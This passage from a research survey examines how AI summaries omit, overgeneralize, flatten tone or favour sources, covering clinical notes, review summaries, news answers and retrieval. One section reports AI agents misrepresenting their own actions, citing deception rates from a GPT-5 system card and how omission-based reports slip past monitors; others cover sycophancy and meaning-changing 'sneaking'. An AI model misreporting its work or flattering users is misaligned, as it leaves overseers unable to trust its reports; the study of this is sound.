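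In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do supply the limits. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests", and each person saw only one version of it. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

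Across all these groups, generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. A scientist who writes a generic sentence may therefore expect a narrower reading than the public will give it. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Peters and colleagues don't claim that these ratings reveal beliefs, but they think the ratings help explain why generics are so common in the models' summaries.

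People and models in the study also had to choose the best way to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's answers were closer to the human ones, and 56% of them were "this study suggests".

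This only partly answers the objection. A third of a point on a five-point scale is modest, and rating how broad a sentence is isn't the same as acting on it. The results also suggest that keeping the past tense would help laypeople less than specialists, because the change from generic to past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues mention an earlier study of laypeople, by Clelland and Haigh, that found no difference in perceived scope between the two tenses. The objection therefore has some merit when only the tense changes.

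The argument that omissions do little harm is much weaker when a summary drops a quantifier. Clelland and Haigh found that people read generics as broader than claims with a quantifier, and Peters and Chin-Yee saw the change from quantified claims to generics more often than any other. Readers also can't always restore what is missing. A cautious person who reads "the drug reduces migraine days" may suspect that it doesn't work for everybody, but she has no way to guess that it works only for people with aura.

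### Missing facts in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues carried out what they believe is the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and recruited 50 doctors to review them. Two doctors checked every sentence of a note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

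| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The 3.45% omission rate is a share of all 49,590 sentences spoken in the consultations, including remarks that don't belong in any medical record, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the notes' coverage of relevant content. The notes must have omitted a higher share of the relevant sentences, but the paper doesn't report how many sentences were relevant.

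On average, a note contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This comparison includes versions of the system that the researchers tried and rejected, so it doesn't describe a finished product. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more dangerous because a larger share of them were major, which is true of any single error, but omissions were far more common. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned medical history, medication or family and social circumstances.

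The instructions to the model made a large difference. In one series of experiments, the researchers added rules such as preserving quantities, recording whether the patient has drug allergies, and including important negative findings like the absence of fever. Major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 61 to none, and minor ones from 130 to 54. This is encouraging, but with only 25 notes, the true rate of notes with a major omission could still be about one in nine. The researchers also compared prompts on the same transcripts, so the best prompt may have done well partly because it suited those particular consultations.

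The notes contained more major errors when the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote them from that list. There were 47 major omissions, compared with 24 under an ordinary structured prompt, and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4. In the experiments by Fox and colleagues, listing the facts first had helped models detect omissions in finished notes, so this step evidently doesn't help with every task.

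Clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Other medical studies report better results for the models. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), raters gave the automated notes 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16. The gap was wider for correctness, at 4.52 against 4.90. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits as accurate but liable to omit clinically relevant information, with a low average potential for harm from any one error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that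 Van Veen and colleagues found language models' summaries as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. However, their models had been adapted to the task, and some of the material consisted of radiology reports. A doctor's overall rating of a summary is also less likely to reveal omissions than a sentence-by-sentence search.

### The Australian regulator's trial

The best-known comparison outside medicine is now mainly of historical interest. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, tested whether a language model could summarize public submissions to an inquiry. It hired Amazon Web Services for a trial that ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to ASIC's account as quoted by interest.co.nz. The trial used Meta's Llama 2 70B.

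Ten employees of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and a language model summarized the same submissions. Reviewers, who didn't know that a machine had written some of the summaries, scored them on coherence, length, and how well they identified recommendations, references to ASIC and references to regulation. The human summaries scored 81% and the machine's 47%, and the human summaries scored higher on every criterion and every submission, according to the press report reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

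The 47% includes marks for coherence and length, so it doesn't measure coverage alone. The reviewers' comments are more informative about omission. According to press coverage quoted at jmason.ie (2024), they said the AI summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context, left out relevant information, and sometimes focused on side issues. Three of the five reviewers guessed they were reading AI text, so the comparison wasn't as blind as ASIC intended. The reviewers thought the summaries could create extra work, because somebody would have to check them against the submissions.

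ASIC noted in its report, quoted by Riotact (2024), that the trial covered one use case with prompts chosen for that kind of inquiry, and it did not generalise the result to all language models. The agency expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) already counted Llama 2 among the older models, so the 81% and 47% are not a sound estimate of how today's systems compare with people.

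### The middle of a long document

A fact's position in the source can affect whether a model uses it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues had models answer a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They changed only that document's position in the set. The models tended to do best when it was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle.

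Answering a question is easier in one respect than writing a summary, because the question tells the model what to look for. Even if a model can find the six fainting cases on page 20 of a trial report when asked about side effects, it may leave them out of a general summary. Alessa and colleagues studied summaries directly, counting cases in which a model favoured material from early in its input.

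Favoring the beginning and end of a document can be reasonable. Journalists put the most important facts at the top of a story, and scientists put theirs in the abstract and the conclusion, so a good human summary would also take more from those places. To separate bias from good judgment, researchers have to test the same fact in different positions. They could put a sentence about fainting on the first, twentieth or last page of a 40-page report, have a model summarize each version many times, and count how many summaries mention it. If fewer did when the sentence was on page 20, its position would be the cause, since its importance hadn't changed.

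The ASIC trial offers weaker evidence that models miss material in the middle of long documents. The human summarizers did especially well at finding references to ASIC in a long document, a task that the trial's report describes as notoriously hard for this kind of model. But the document's length alone could explain that result. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but they may not use all parts of them equally well. The 2023 results come from models that companies have long since replaced, so they can't show how large the effect is in 2026.

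### Do newer models leave out less?

The same caution applies to most of the figures above. Peters and Chin-Yee tested no model newer than March 2025, and the follow-up study used ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which also date from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the overgeneralization test on models released in 2026. The problem grew between the two generations of models that Peters and Chin-Yee compared, which is a reason to doubt that it has gone away, but it has not necessarily kept growing.

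The closest thing to an update concerns a different task, answering questions about research papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared 75 answers from each of four models with experts' answers about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations or distortions. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had seven and two, respectively.

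Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations but left something out in 68 of its 75 answers, the most of the four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 64, the fewest. A difference of four answers is too small to show that larger models omit more, but the result does show that a model can avoid inventing things and still leave out what an expert would have included. The models also tended to leave out the same information, so asking a second model may not supply what's missing.

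The study counted something as an omission if it was in the expert's answer but not in the model's. 51 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 62 of GPT-5's also included information that the expert hadn't given and that the researchers did not class as an error. Some of it may have been padding, and some may have been evidence that the expert missed. The count of 68 answers with omissions therefore reflects how the model departed from one expert's selection, and a second expert might have chosen differently.

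## Do the summaries lean to one side?

Suppose 1,000 people each read a different AI summary of one hotel's guest reviews and then rate the hotel out of ten. Every summary distorts the reviews enough to move its reader's rating by one point. If each summary is equally likely to raise or lower the rating, the errors mostly cancel, and the average rating will typically be off by about 0.03 points. If 60% of the summaries raise the rating and 40% lower it, the average will be about 0.2 points too high, and adding more readers won't correct it.

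Random distortion still does harm, because one person's mistake in booking a bad hotel isn't undone by another's mistake in avoiding a good one. But a lean in one direction also shifts outcomes that depend on many people's judgments, such as which hotels stay in business or how a town votes on a new road.

Chance errors and a consistent lean are hard to tell apart when a product gives everybody the same text. If a summary happens to leave out a complaint and a search engine shows it to a million people, it will mislead them all in the same way. To find out whether a model leans, researchers need to check summaries of many sources and record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes.

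### How often the tone changes

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, argue that existing tests of AI summaries largely overlook framing, and they offer a benchmark for measuring it in news summaries. Alessa and colleagues measured a simpler property, the overall tone of a text. Their sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Six models summarized them, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change rate is

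φ = (1/*n*) × Σ [label of source ≠ label of summary]

where *n* is the number of summaries, and the bracket counts as 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

The researchers also tested whether summaries favoured the beginning of a source. They cut each source into three equal parts and had a program score how close in meaning the summary was to each part, with 1 as the highest score. The primacy score is

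ψ = (1/*n*) × Σ [similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05]

The results for the first four models in the table below also appear in the paper's July 2025 draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025). The researchers added the last two models after a peer reviewer asked for them.

| Model | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Favoured the beginning: reviews | Favoured the beginning: interviews |
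|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The two figures in the published abstract, 26.42% for tone and 10.12% for the beginning, are each the average of twelve rates. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards.

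Part of the 26.42% may come from mistakes by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that it had matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If a grader mislabels 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are unrelated, about 15% of pairs will contain at least one mistake, and nearly all of those pairs will look like a change of tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models had rates of 14.5% to 16.0% on reviews, so in the worst case grading mistakes could explain nearly all of their apparent changes. They probably explain less, because a grader that mislabels a review may well mislabel its summary in the same way, and some customers give stars that don't fit their words. The rates for interviews are well above 15%, but the check against star ratings covered only reviews.

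Mixed texts are the hardest to label, and the draft's own example is mixed. A customer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful, then complains about its storage, connection and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the good points, lists the faults and includes the return. The grader labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. But the summary could also be read as a fair account of what a disappointed customer wrote.

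The primacy score ignores the end of the source, and Alessa and colleagues describe its margin of 0.05 as a simple heuristic. They defended the score by arguing that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer in charge of the paper answered that if this were true, "there would be no point in summarization". Still, favouring early material can make summaries lean to one side if most sources follow the same order. For example, if customers usually praised a product before criticizing it, such summaries would make them sound happier than they were.

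Another reviewer objected that without human-written summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether any of these rates is unusual. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they hadn't shown models to be better or worse than people, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers aren't an option.

### Which way the tone moves

A framing-change rate of 26% is compatible with no lean at all, since the changes could go equally in both directions. The draft gives the direction of the changes for four of the models. Added up by where the tone ended, they come to:

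| Model | Source | Became positive | Became neutral | Became negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reviews | 4.0% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reviews | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reviews | 3.9% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Reviews | 3.8% | 28.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Interviews | 3.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Interviews | 2.7% | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Interviews | 2.1% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
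| Phi-3 Mini | Interviews | 3.3% | 15.5% | 7.4% |

In every row, the most common change was to neutral. Most of the reviews that became neutral had been positive, while most of the interviews that did so had been negative.

The draft's figures for reviews don't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 7.9% of the reviews sound better and 8.1% sound worse, counting any move between the three labels. The two Llama models were nearly as even. Phi-3 Mini made 10.7% sound better and 23.8% sound worse. With interviews, all four models made somewhat more texts sound better than worse. These comparisons depend on the mix of sources. If most of the reviews were positive to start with, as online reviews usually are, more of them had room to move down than up. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which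 changed the tone of interviews most often, could lean differently from the other four.

Summaries that shift a text's tone toward neutral also lean, even when they raise the tone of as many texts as they lower. They make bad products look better and good ones look worse, so someone comparing two headlamps by their summaries would find it harder to tell which one customers had hated.

### The test with 70 shoppers

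Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a change of tone affects what people choose. They showed 70 people, recruited online, texts about household goods such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some texts were original reviews with a neutral or negative tone, and others were AI summaries that made such reviews sound positive. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

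The published abstract says that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points between 52% and 84%. Readers of the summaries were about 60% more likely to choose the product. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded figures, 52.3% and 83.7%, but wrongly reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time about the products. That figure, 60.33% in the paper, comes from a separate test in which models had to say whether political news stories from after their training were true.

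The result doesn't describe AI summaries in general. According to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's own account of the work, the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the draft, only about 4% of review summaries became positive. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by the full 31 points, 100 summaries would produce about one extra purchase. That estimate doesn't subtract the purchases lost when a summary made a well-liked product sound mediocre.

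The experiment shows that a large change of tone can affect readers a great deal, but the size of the effect is less certain. Participants compared summaries with original reviews, and a short text may sell a product better than a long one whatever its tone. A comparison with short, faithful summaries would separate the two effects. The researchers also report a chi-squared value of 78, which is impossible with one yes-or-no answer from each of the 70 participants, so each must have judged several products. The standard chi-squared test treats all the answers as independent, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

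### Hotel summaries on a live website

Experiments like these give models a plain request to summarize, but a company that puts summaries on its website may use a different model, its own instructions and a filter. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), a set of conference slides, compares one such product, TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities, with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average sentiment score was 0.94 for the summaries and 0.71 for the reviews. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. It peaked at ratings of about 2.5 to 3 stars and disappeared near 5 stars.

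If these scores can be taken at face value, the summaries are too positive about the hotels that travellers most need to be warned about. But the scoring method alone can create such a gap. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text to get a total *x*, then converts it to *x*/√(*x*² + 15) to keep it between −1 and +1.

Suppose nine guests each write a review with a total of +8 and a tenth writes one with a total of −8. Their scores are 0.90 and −0.90, and the average of all ten is 0.72. A proportionate summary with the same amount of emotional wording as one review would be nine parts praise to one part complaint. Its total would be 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4, and its score would be 0.86. If three of the ten guests had complained, the reviews would average 0.36 and a proportionate summary would score 0.64. A fair summary would therefore look too positive,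 and the gap would be wider for the hotel with more complaints.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that TripAdvisor's summaries are fair, and it may account for only part of the gap. A better test would count how many of guests' most common complaints about each hotel appear in its summary. According to the slides, the summaries' scores also vary less than the reviews' scores, so hotels seem more alike than guests found them. VADER's formula contributes to this too, because it pushes the scores of all strongly positive texts toward 1.

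### The same care records for a man and a woman

A model could treat sources fairly on average and still lean against one group of people. Researchers can detect this by changing a single detail in a source and comparing the summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with a London local authority's records of 617 older people. He made a male and a female version of the records, with the same care needs in each, and had language models summarize both.

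Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender on any of the study's measures, while Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Gemma's summaries about men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language than its summaries about women. Gemma also played down women's needs more often than men's.

Two invented sentences show how this could happen without either being false. "He cannot climb the stairs without help" and "She lives at home and manages the stairs with help" could both describe the same record. The first sounds like a problem that needs attention, and the second like one already solved. If social workers used such summaries to decide how much care to offer, a woman could get less than a man with identical needs. Readers of her summary wouldn't notice anything wrong because they wouldn't have the man's to compare it with.

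Rickman measured the summaries but did not test what social workers would do with them. Although both models date from 2024, the difference between them still shows that using a language model doesn't have to introduce a lean of this kind. A council could run the same test on any model before buying it.

### Views that few people hold

When the source is a collection of opinions, a summary can lean to one side by leaving out the minority. Suppose a town asks residents about closing a street to cars and receives 200 comments, 180 in favor and 20 against. Four of the opponents point out that disabled patients could no longer reach the clinic. "Most residents support closing the street" is a true summary, but councillors who read only that won't learn about the access problem, which they might be able to solve with one parking space.

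The four comments can also disappear before the model writes anything. Processing a large collection of opinions is expensive, so some systems pass on only a sample. If the model receives a random 20 of the 200 comments, there is a 65% chance that none of the four is included.

Yusen Zhang and colleagues, in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), tested nine language models on reviews, social media posts and transcripts. They counted a summary as fair if it didn't under-represent any group's perspective compared with the source. Both the models' summaries and the human-written ones scored poorly, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Proportional representation is also a limited goal. The four comments about the clinic are 2% of the total, so a proportional summary of 100 words would give them two words. Their content justifies more space, but only someone who understands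 the decision can recognize that.

Governments have started to use language models on real consultations. The Australian regulator ran an early trial in 2024. In May 2025 the UK government announced that its tool Consult had sorted responses by theme in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with results nearly identical to those of officials. That is a good sign for common themes, but overall agreement is a poor test of whether a tool finds rare ones. A tool that missed all four comments about the clinic and sorted the other 196 correctly would still agree with a human on 98% of the comments. A better test would be to pick out the rare but important points by hand and count how many the tool finds.

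### Rewording that changes the meaning

A grader with three labels for tone misses many changes. If a summary changes a customer's complaint that a charger "sometimes overheats" to "can run warm", the grader may well label both texts negative. Graders who look for any change of meaning find far more. In *DarkBench*, Kran and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts that could bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One kind, which they call "sneaking", is changing the meaning of a user's text while rewording or condensing it. They report it in 79% of the conversations that tested for it, more often than most of the other kinds.

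This figure depends heavily on the judgment of the language models that did the grading, because almost any paraphrase alters something and the grader has to decide which alterations are large enough to matter. Some of the graders also came from the same companies as the models under test, and might miss the same things. In the experiments by Fox and colleagues, model graders were much better at detecting altered content than omissions, so a grader could be too strict about wording and still miss an omission.

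The rate also doesn't show which way the summaries lean, because softening a harsh text and sharpening a mild one both count as sneaking. The two studies used different texts and different criteria for distortion, so neither 79% nor the 26.42% reported by Alessa and colleagues is a general rate of how often models distort what they summarize.

### Why would a summary lean?

One possible cause is the text a model learned from. If writers tend to describe older women as coping and older men as ill, a model may repeat the pattern. Rickman's results fit this explanation. The two versions of each record described the same needs, so the difference in Gemma's summaries must have come from the model. But Gemma and Llama 3 differ in their later tuning as well as their training text, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference.

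Quan and Shen similarly suggest that when a hotel has few reviews, the model falls back on positive language it learned elsewhere. The larger gap for such hotels is consistent with this, but they saw only the finished summaries and couldn't tell whether the gap came from the model's own tendencies or from TripAdvisor's instructions.

Another possible explanation is *preference tuning*, a stage of training that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. Usually, people compare pairs of summaries, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer calm summaries, or if strong language is risky because it pleases some readers and annoys others, the model may learn to avoid strong language.

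Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, tested this on two small models, using Reddit posts and news articles with a clear emotional tone. They measured how much sentiment varied across the summaries, since a model that makes everything neutral produces little variation. They report that this variation fell by 30% to 40% after preference tuning. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the tuned model's summaries more neutral. Another tuning method, which needs no separate reward model, had a smaller effect in the same direction.

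Their explanation for the drop is less convincing. During tuning, the model tries to maximize

reward − β × log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the tuned model gives to a summary and π₀ is the probability that it gave before tuning. The second term stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and a larger β means a stronger pull back. Krasitskii and colleagues blame this pull for most of the lost emotion. But the model's summaries were more emotional before tuning, so a stronger pull toward that earlier behaviour ought to preserve emotion. Their results go the other way:

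| β (strength of the pull back) | Variation in sentiment |
|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.210 |
| 0.05 | 0.184 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.073 |

Either something else in the training changed along with β, or the formula doesn't describe what happened. The study is a preprint, and its result needs to be replicated on larger models. It is reasonable evidence that preference tuning can flatten tone, but only weak evidence of how tuning does so. The four models in the draft by Alessa and colleagues also changed texts to neutral more often than to anything else, which is what we would expect if tuning flattens tone, but they didn't compare those models with untuned versions.

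There is better evidence for the influence of instructions, which Asgari and colleagues found with clinical notes. If an instruction can make a model keep the facts about allergies, a company's standing instructions can presumably make it emphasize a hotel's swimming pool. A travel site that earns money from bookings has a reason to want favorable summaries, but that isn't evidence that any site has instructed a model to write them. The simplest test would be to have the same model summarize the same reviews with and without the company's instructions, but only the company can do this.

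Users also give instructions. Someone who asks what is wrong with a hotel will get a list of faults and know why. The danger is greater when she doesn't notice the assumption in her question. Asking "Why is this hotel so popular?" can produce a summary of the praise, which she may later remember as a summary of all the reviews.

Finally, a model may flatter its user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on texts such as arguments and poems. The assistants commented more favourably when users said they liked the text, and less favourably when users said they disliked it. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Preference tuning could therefore teach a model to flatter.

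That study tested comments on a text rather than summaries, and its assistants are now several generations old. But if summaries show the same pattern, a test that measures only the average tilt would miss it. Suppose supporters and opponents of a new road each get a summary tilted toward what they already think. The tilts cancel out across all readers, so the model appears balanced, while the two groups move further apart. To detect this, researchers would have to keep the source the same and vary what users say about themselves.

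### When an AI agent reports on its own work

An AI *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by editing a program and running it, and then reports the outcome to a person. That report is also a summary, and the person supervising the agent uses it to judge whether the work is finished. Because the agent is summarizing its own work, an obvious worry is that the report will lean toward good news.

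OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, gives rates for one form of this. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or the actions it had taken. In conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of responses by o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of those by GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. In a coding test meant to expose the behaviour, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. Both models are more than a year old. Rates from different developers' tests also can't be compared directly, because each developer chooses its own tasks and definition of a misreport.

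A rate of 2.1% is a share of all responses, most of which had no failure to report. Suppose an agent fails at 50 of 1,000 tasks. If 21 of its 1,000 reports are false, and each presents a failure as a success, the supervisor never hears about 42% of the failures. The same 21 errors would matter much less if they were random, because most of them would report a success as a failure, and the supervisor would waste some time looking for problems that didn't exist.

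A monitor that looks only for false statements will miss reports that mislead by omission. "All the tests that ran passed" is accurate even if three tests never ran. To catch the omission, the supervisor has to know how many tests should have run.

Supervisors have an advantage over most readers of digests because the software around an agent can record every command and its result, giving them a complete source to check that doesn't rely on the agent's memory. But a day's record can run to thousands of lines, so a busy company may well give it to a second language model and read that model's summary instead.

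## Which sources reach the summary in the first place?

The distortions described so far arise when a model condenses a text it already has. An AI search tool must first find the text. If it never finds the report of the migraine trial, its answer can't mention the fainting, however well the model summarizes.

### From a question to a handful of links

Most AI search tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program fetches texts and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies keep many details to themselves, and the numbers differ between products, but the usual steps are these:

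1. A program called a crawler copies web pages into an index. Paywalls keep it out of some pages, and publishers can ask it to stay away from others.
2. A language model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. "Does the new migraine drug work?" might become "new migraine drug trial results" and "new migraine drug effectiveness", neither of which asks about side effects.
3. The system compares the queries with short passages from the indexed pages and keeps perhaps a hundred of the closest.
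4. A slower program reads each of these passages together with the question and ranks them again. It may also take account of a page's date or its site's reputation.
5. The system gives the top ten or twenty passages to the model, which writes the answer.
6. The model, or another program, adds links to some of the pages.

To compare a query with a passage, many systems convert each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is

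similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

where *q* and *p* are the two lists, *q* · *p* is what you get by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, and |*q*| and |*p*| are their lengths as vectors. The highest possible score is 1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the passage is true.

Here are some invented scores for the question "Does the new migraine drug work?":

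| Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's website: "Does our new migraine drug work? Yes." | 0.93 |
| Newspaper: "New migraine drug works, trial finds" | 0.88 |
| Patients' forum: "It worked for my migraines" | 0.81 |
| Trial report, paragraph on migraine days | 0.74 |
| Trial report, paragraph on fainting | 0.49 |

If the tool uses only the top three passages, the trial report is left out, and readers can't tell from the answer that it exists. If the tool uses four, the answer can link to the trial report, but the model still doesn't receive the paragraph on fainting. That may be worse for readers, who will assume that an answer citing the report reflects all of it.

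Research assistants, often sold as "deep research", repeat these steps many times, using what they have read to choose the next search. This can fill gaps, such as when one page mentions fainting and the assistant looks for more about it. But if the first pages mention only the benefit, the later searches may focus on it too. An audit of AI search and deep-research tools, quoted in BroBible's *About A Third Of AI Search Tool Answers Are Not Supported*, found that adding sources did not reliably improve accuracy, and that some tools listed sources they never cited.

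Even a tool with a small, carefully chosen collection has to retrieve the right parts of it. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by European media organizations, answers only from its partners' articles, so its users at least know where the evidence comes from. Its team reports that the chatbot is more likely to draw on articles from the wrong period when a question is general. The team began with the fastest available model, found that the answers lacked details from the articles, and switched to a slower one.

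Retrieval can fail even when the right page is easy to find. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Some invented links, and some cited copies on other sites, leaving out the original publisher. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. The tools are now old, and identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, but it fairly tests whether a tool can distinguish an original from a copy.

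### When broadcasters checked the answers

The largest study of AI answers about news comes from the European Broadcasting Union, or EBU, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Some added questions of their own. The questions ranged from "Is Türkiye in the EU?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and nobody chose them to trip the assistants up. In all, 271 journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers. These are the results for the common questions:

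| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Editorializing (only answers that referred to the broadcaster's content) | 6% |

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the rate at 45% in its full title. This overstates misrepresentation, because the 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing or unhelpful link. Among answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. Many of the significant sourcing problems came from Gemini, which had them in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined.

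The 14% for missing context is the study's closest figure to a rate of harmful omissions. Reviewers judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough facts and perspectives to understand the matter. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for the others. Swedish reviewers thought this was probably because its answers were the shortest.

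Editorializing means adding an opinion or value judgment that is not in the cited source. ChatGPT, for instance, described Trump's methods of setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

Other problems came from the choice of sources. Asked how long Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. None of them mentioned that constitutional changes had allowed him to stay in power so long. Asked about the World Cup, Copilot used only material from FIFA, football's governing body, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football".

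Assistants sometimes said that a source didn't exist. ChatGPT falsely told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had nothing on the World Cup. Perplexity correctly reported that a Georgian broadcaster's website had no information about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, but then concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one. Long lists of links could also mislead, by making an answer seem better sourced than it was. Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar but referred to only three of them.

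The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists reviewed, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in 2025, and the share with significant problems of context fell from 22% to 13%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, neither drop is likely to be due to chance. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement. The BBC also used paid versions of three assistants in the first round but free versions in the second, which could hide some of the improvement.

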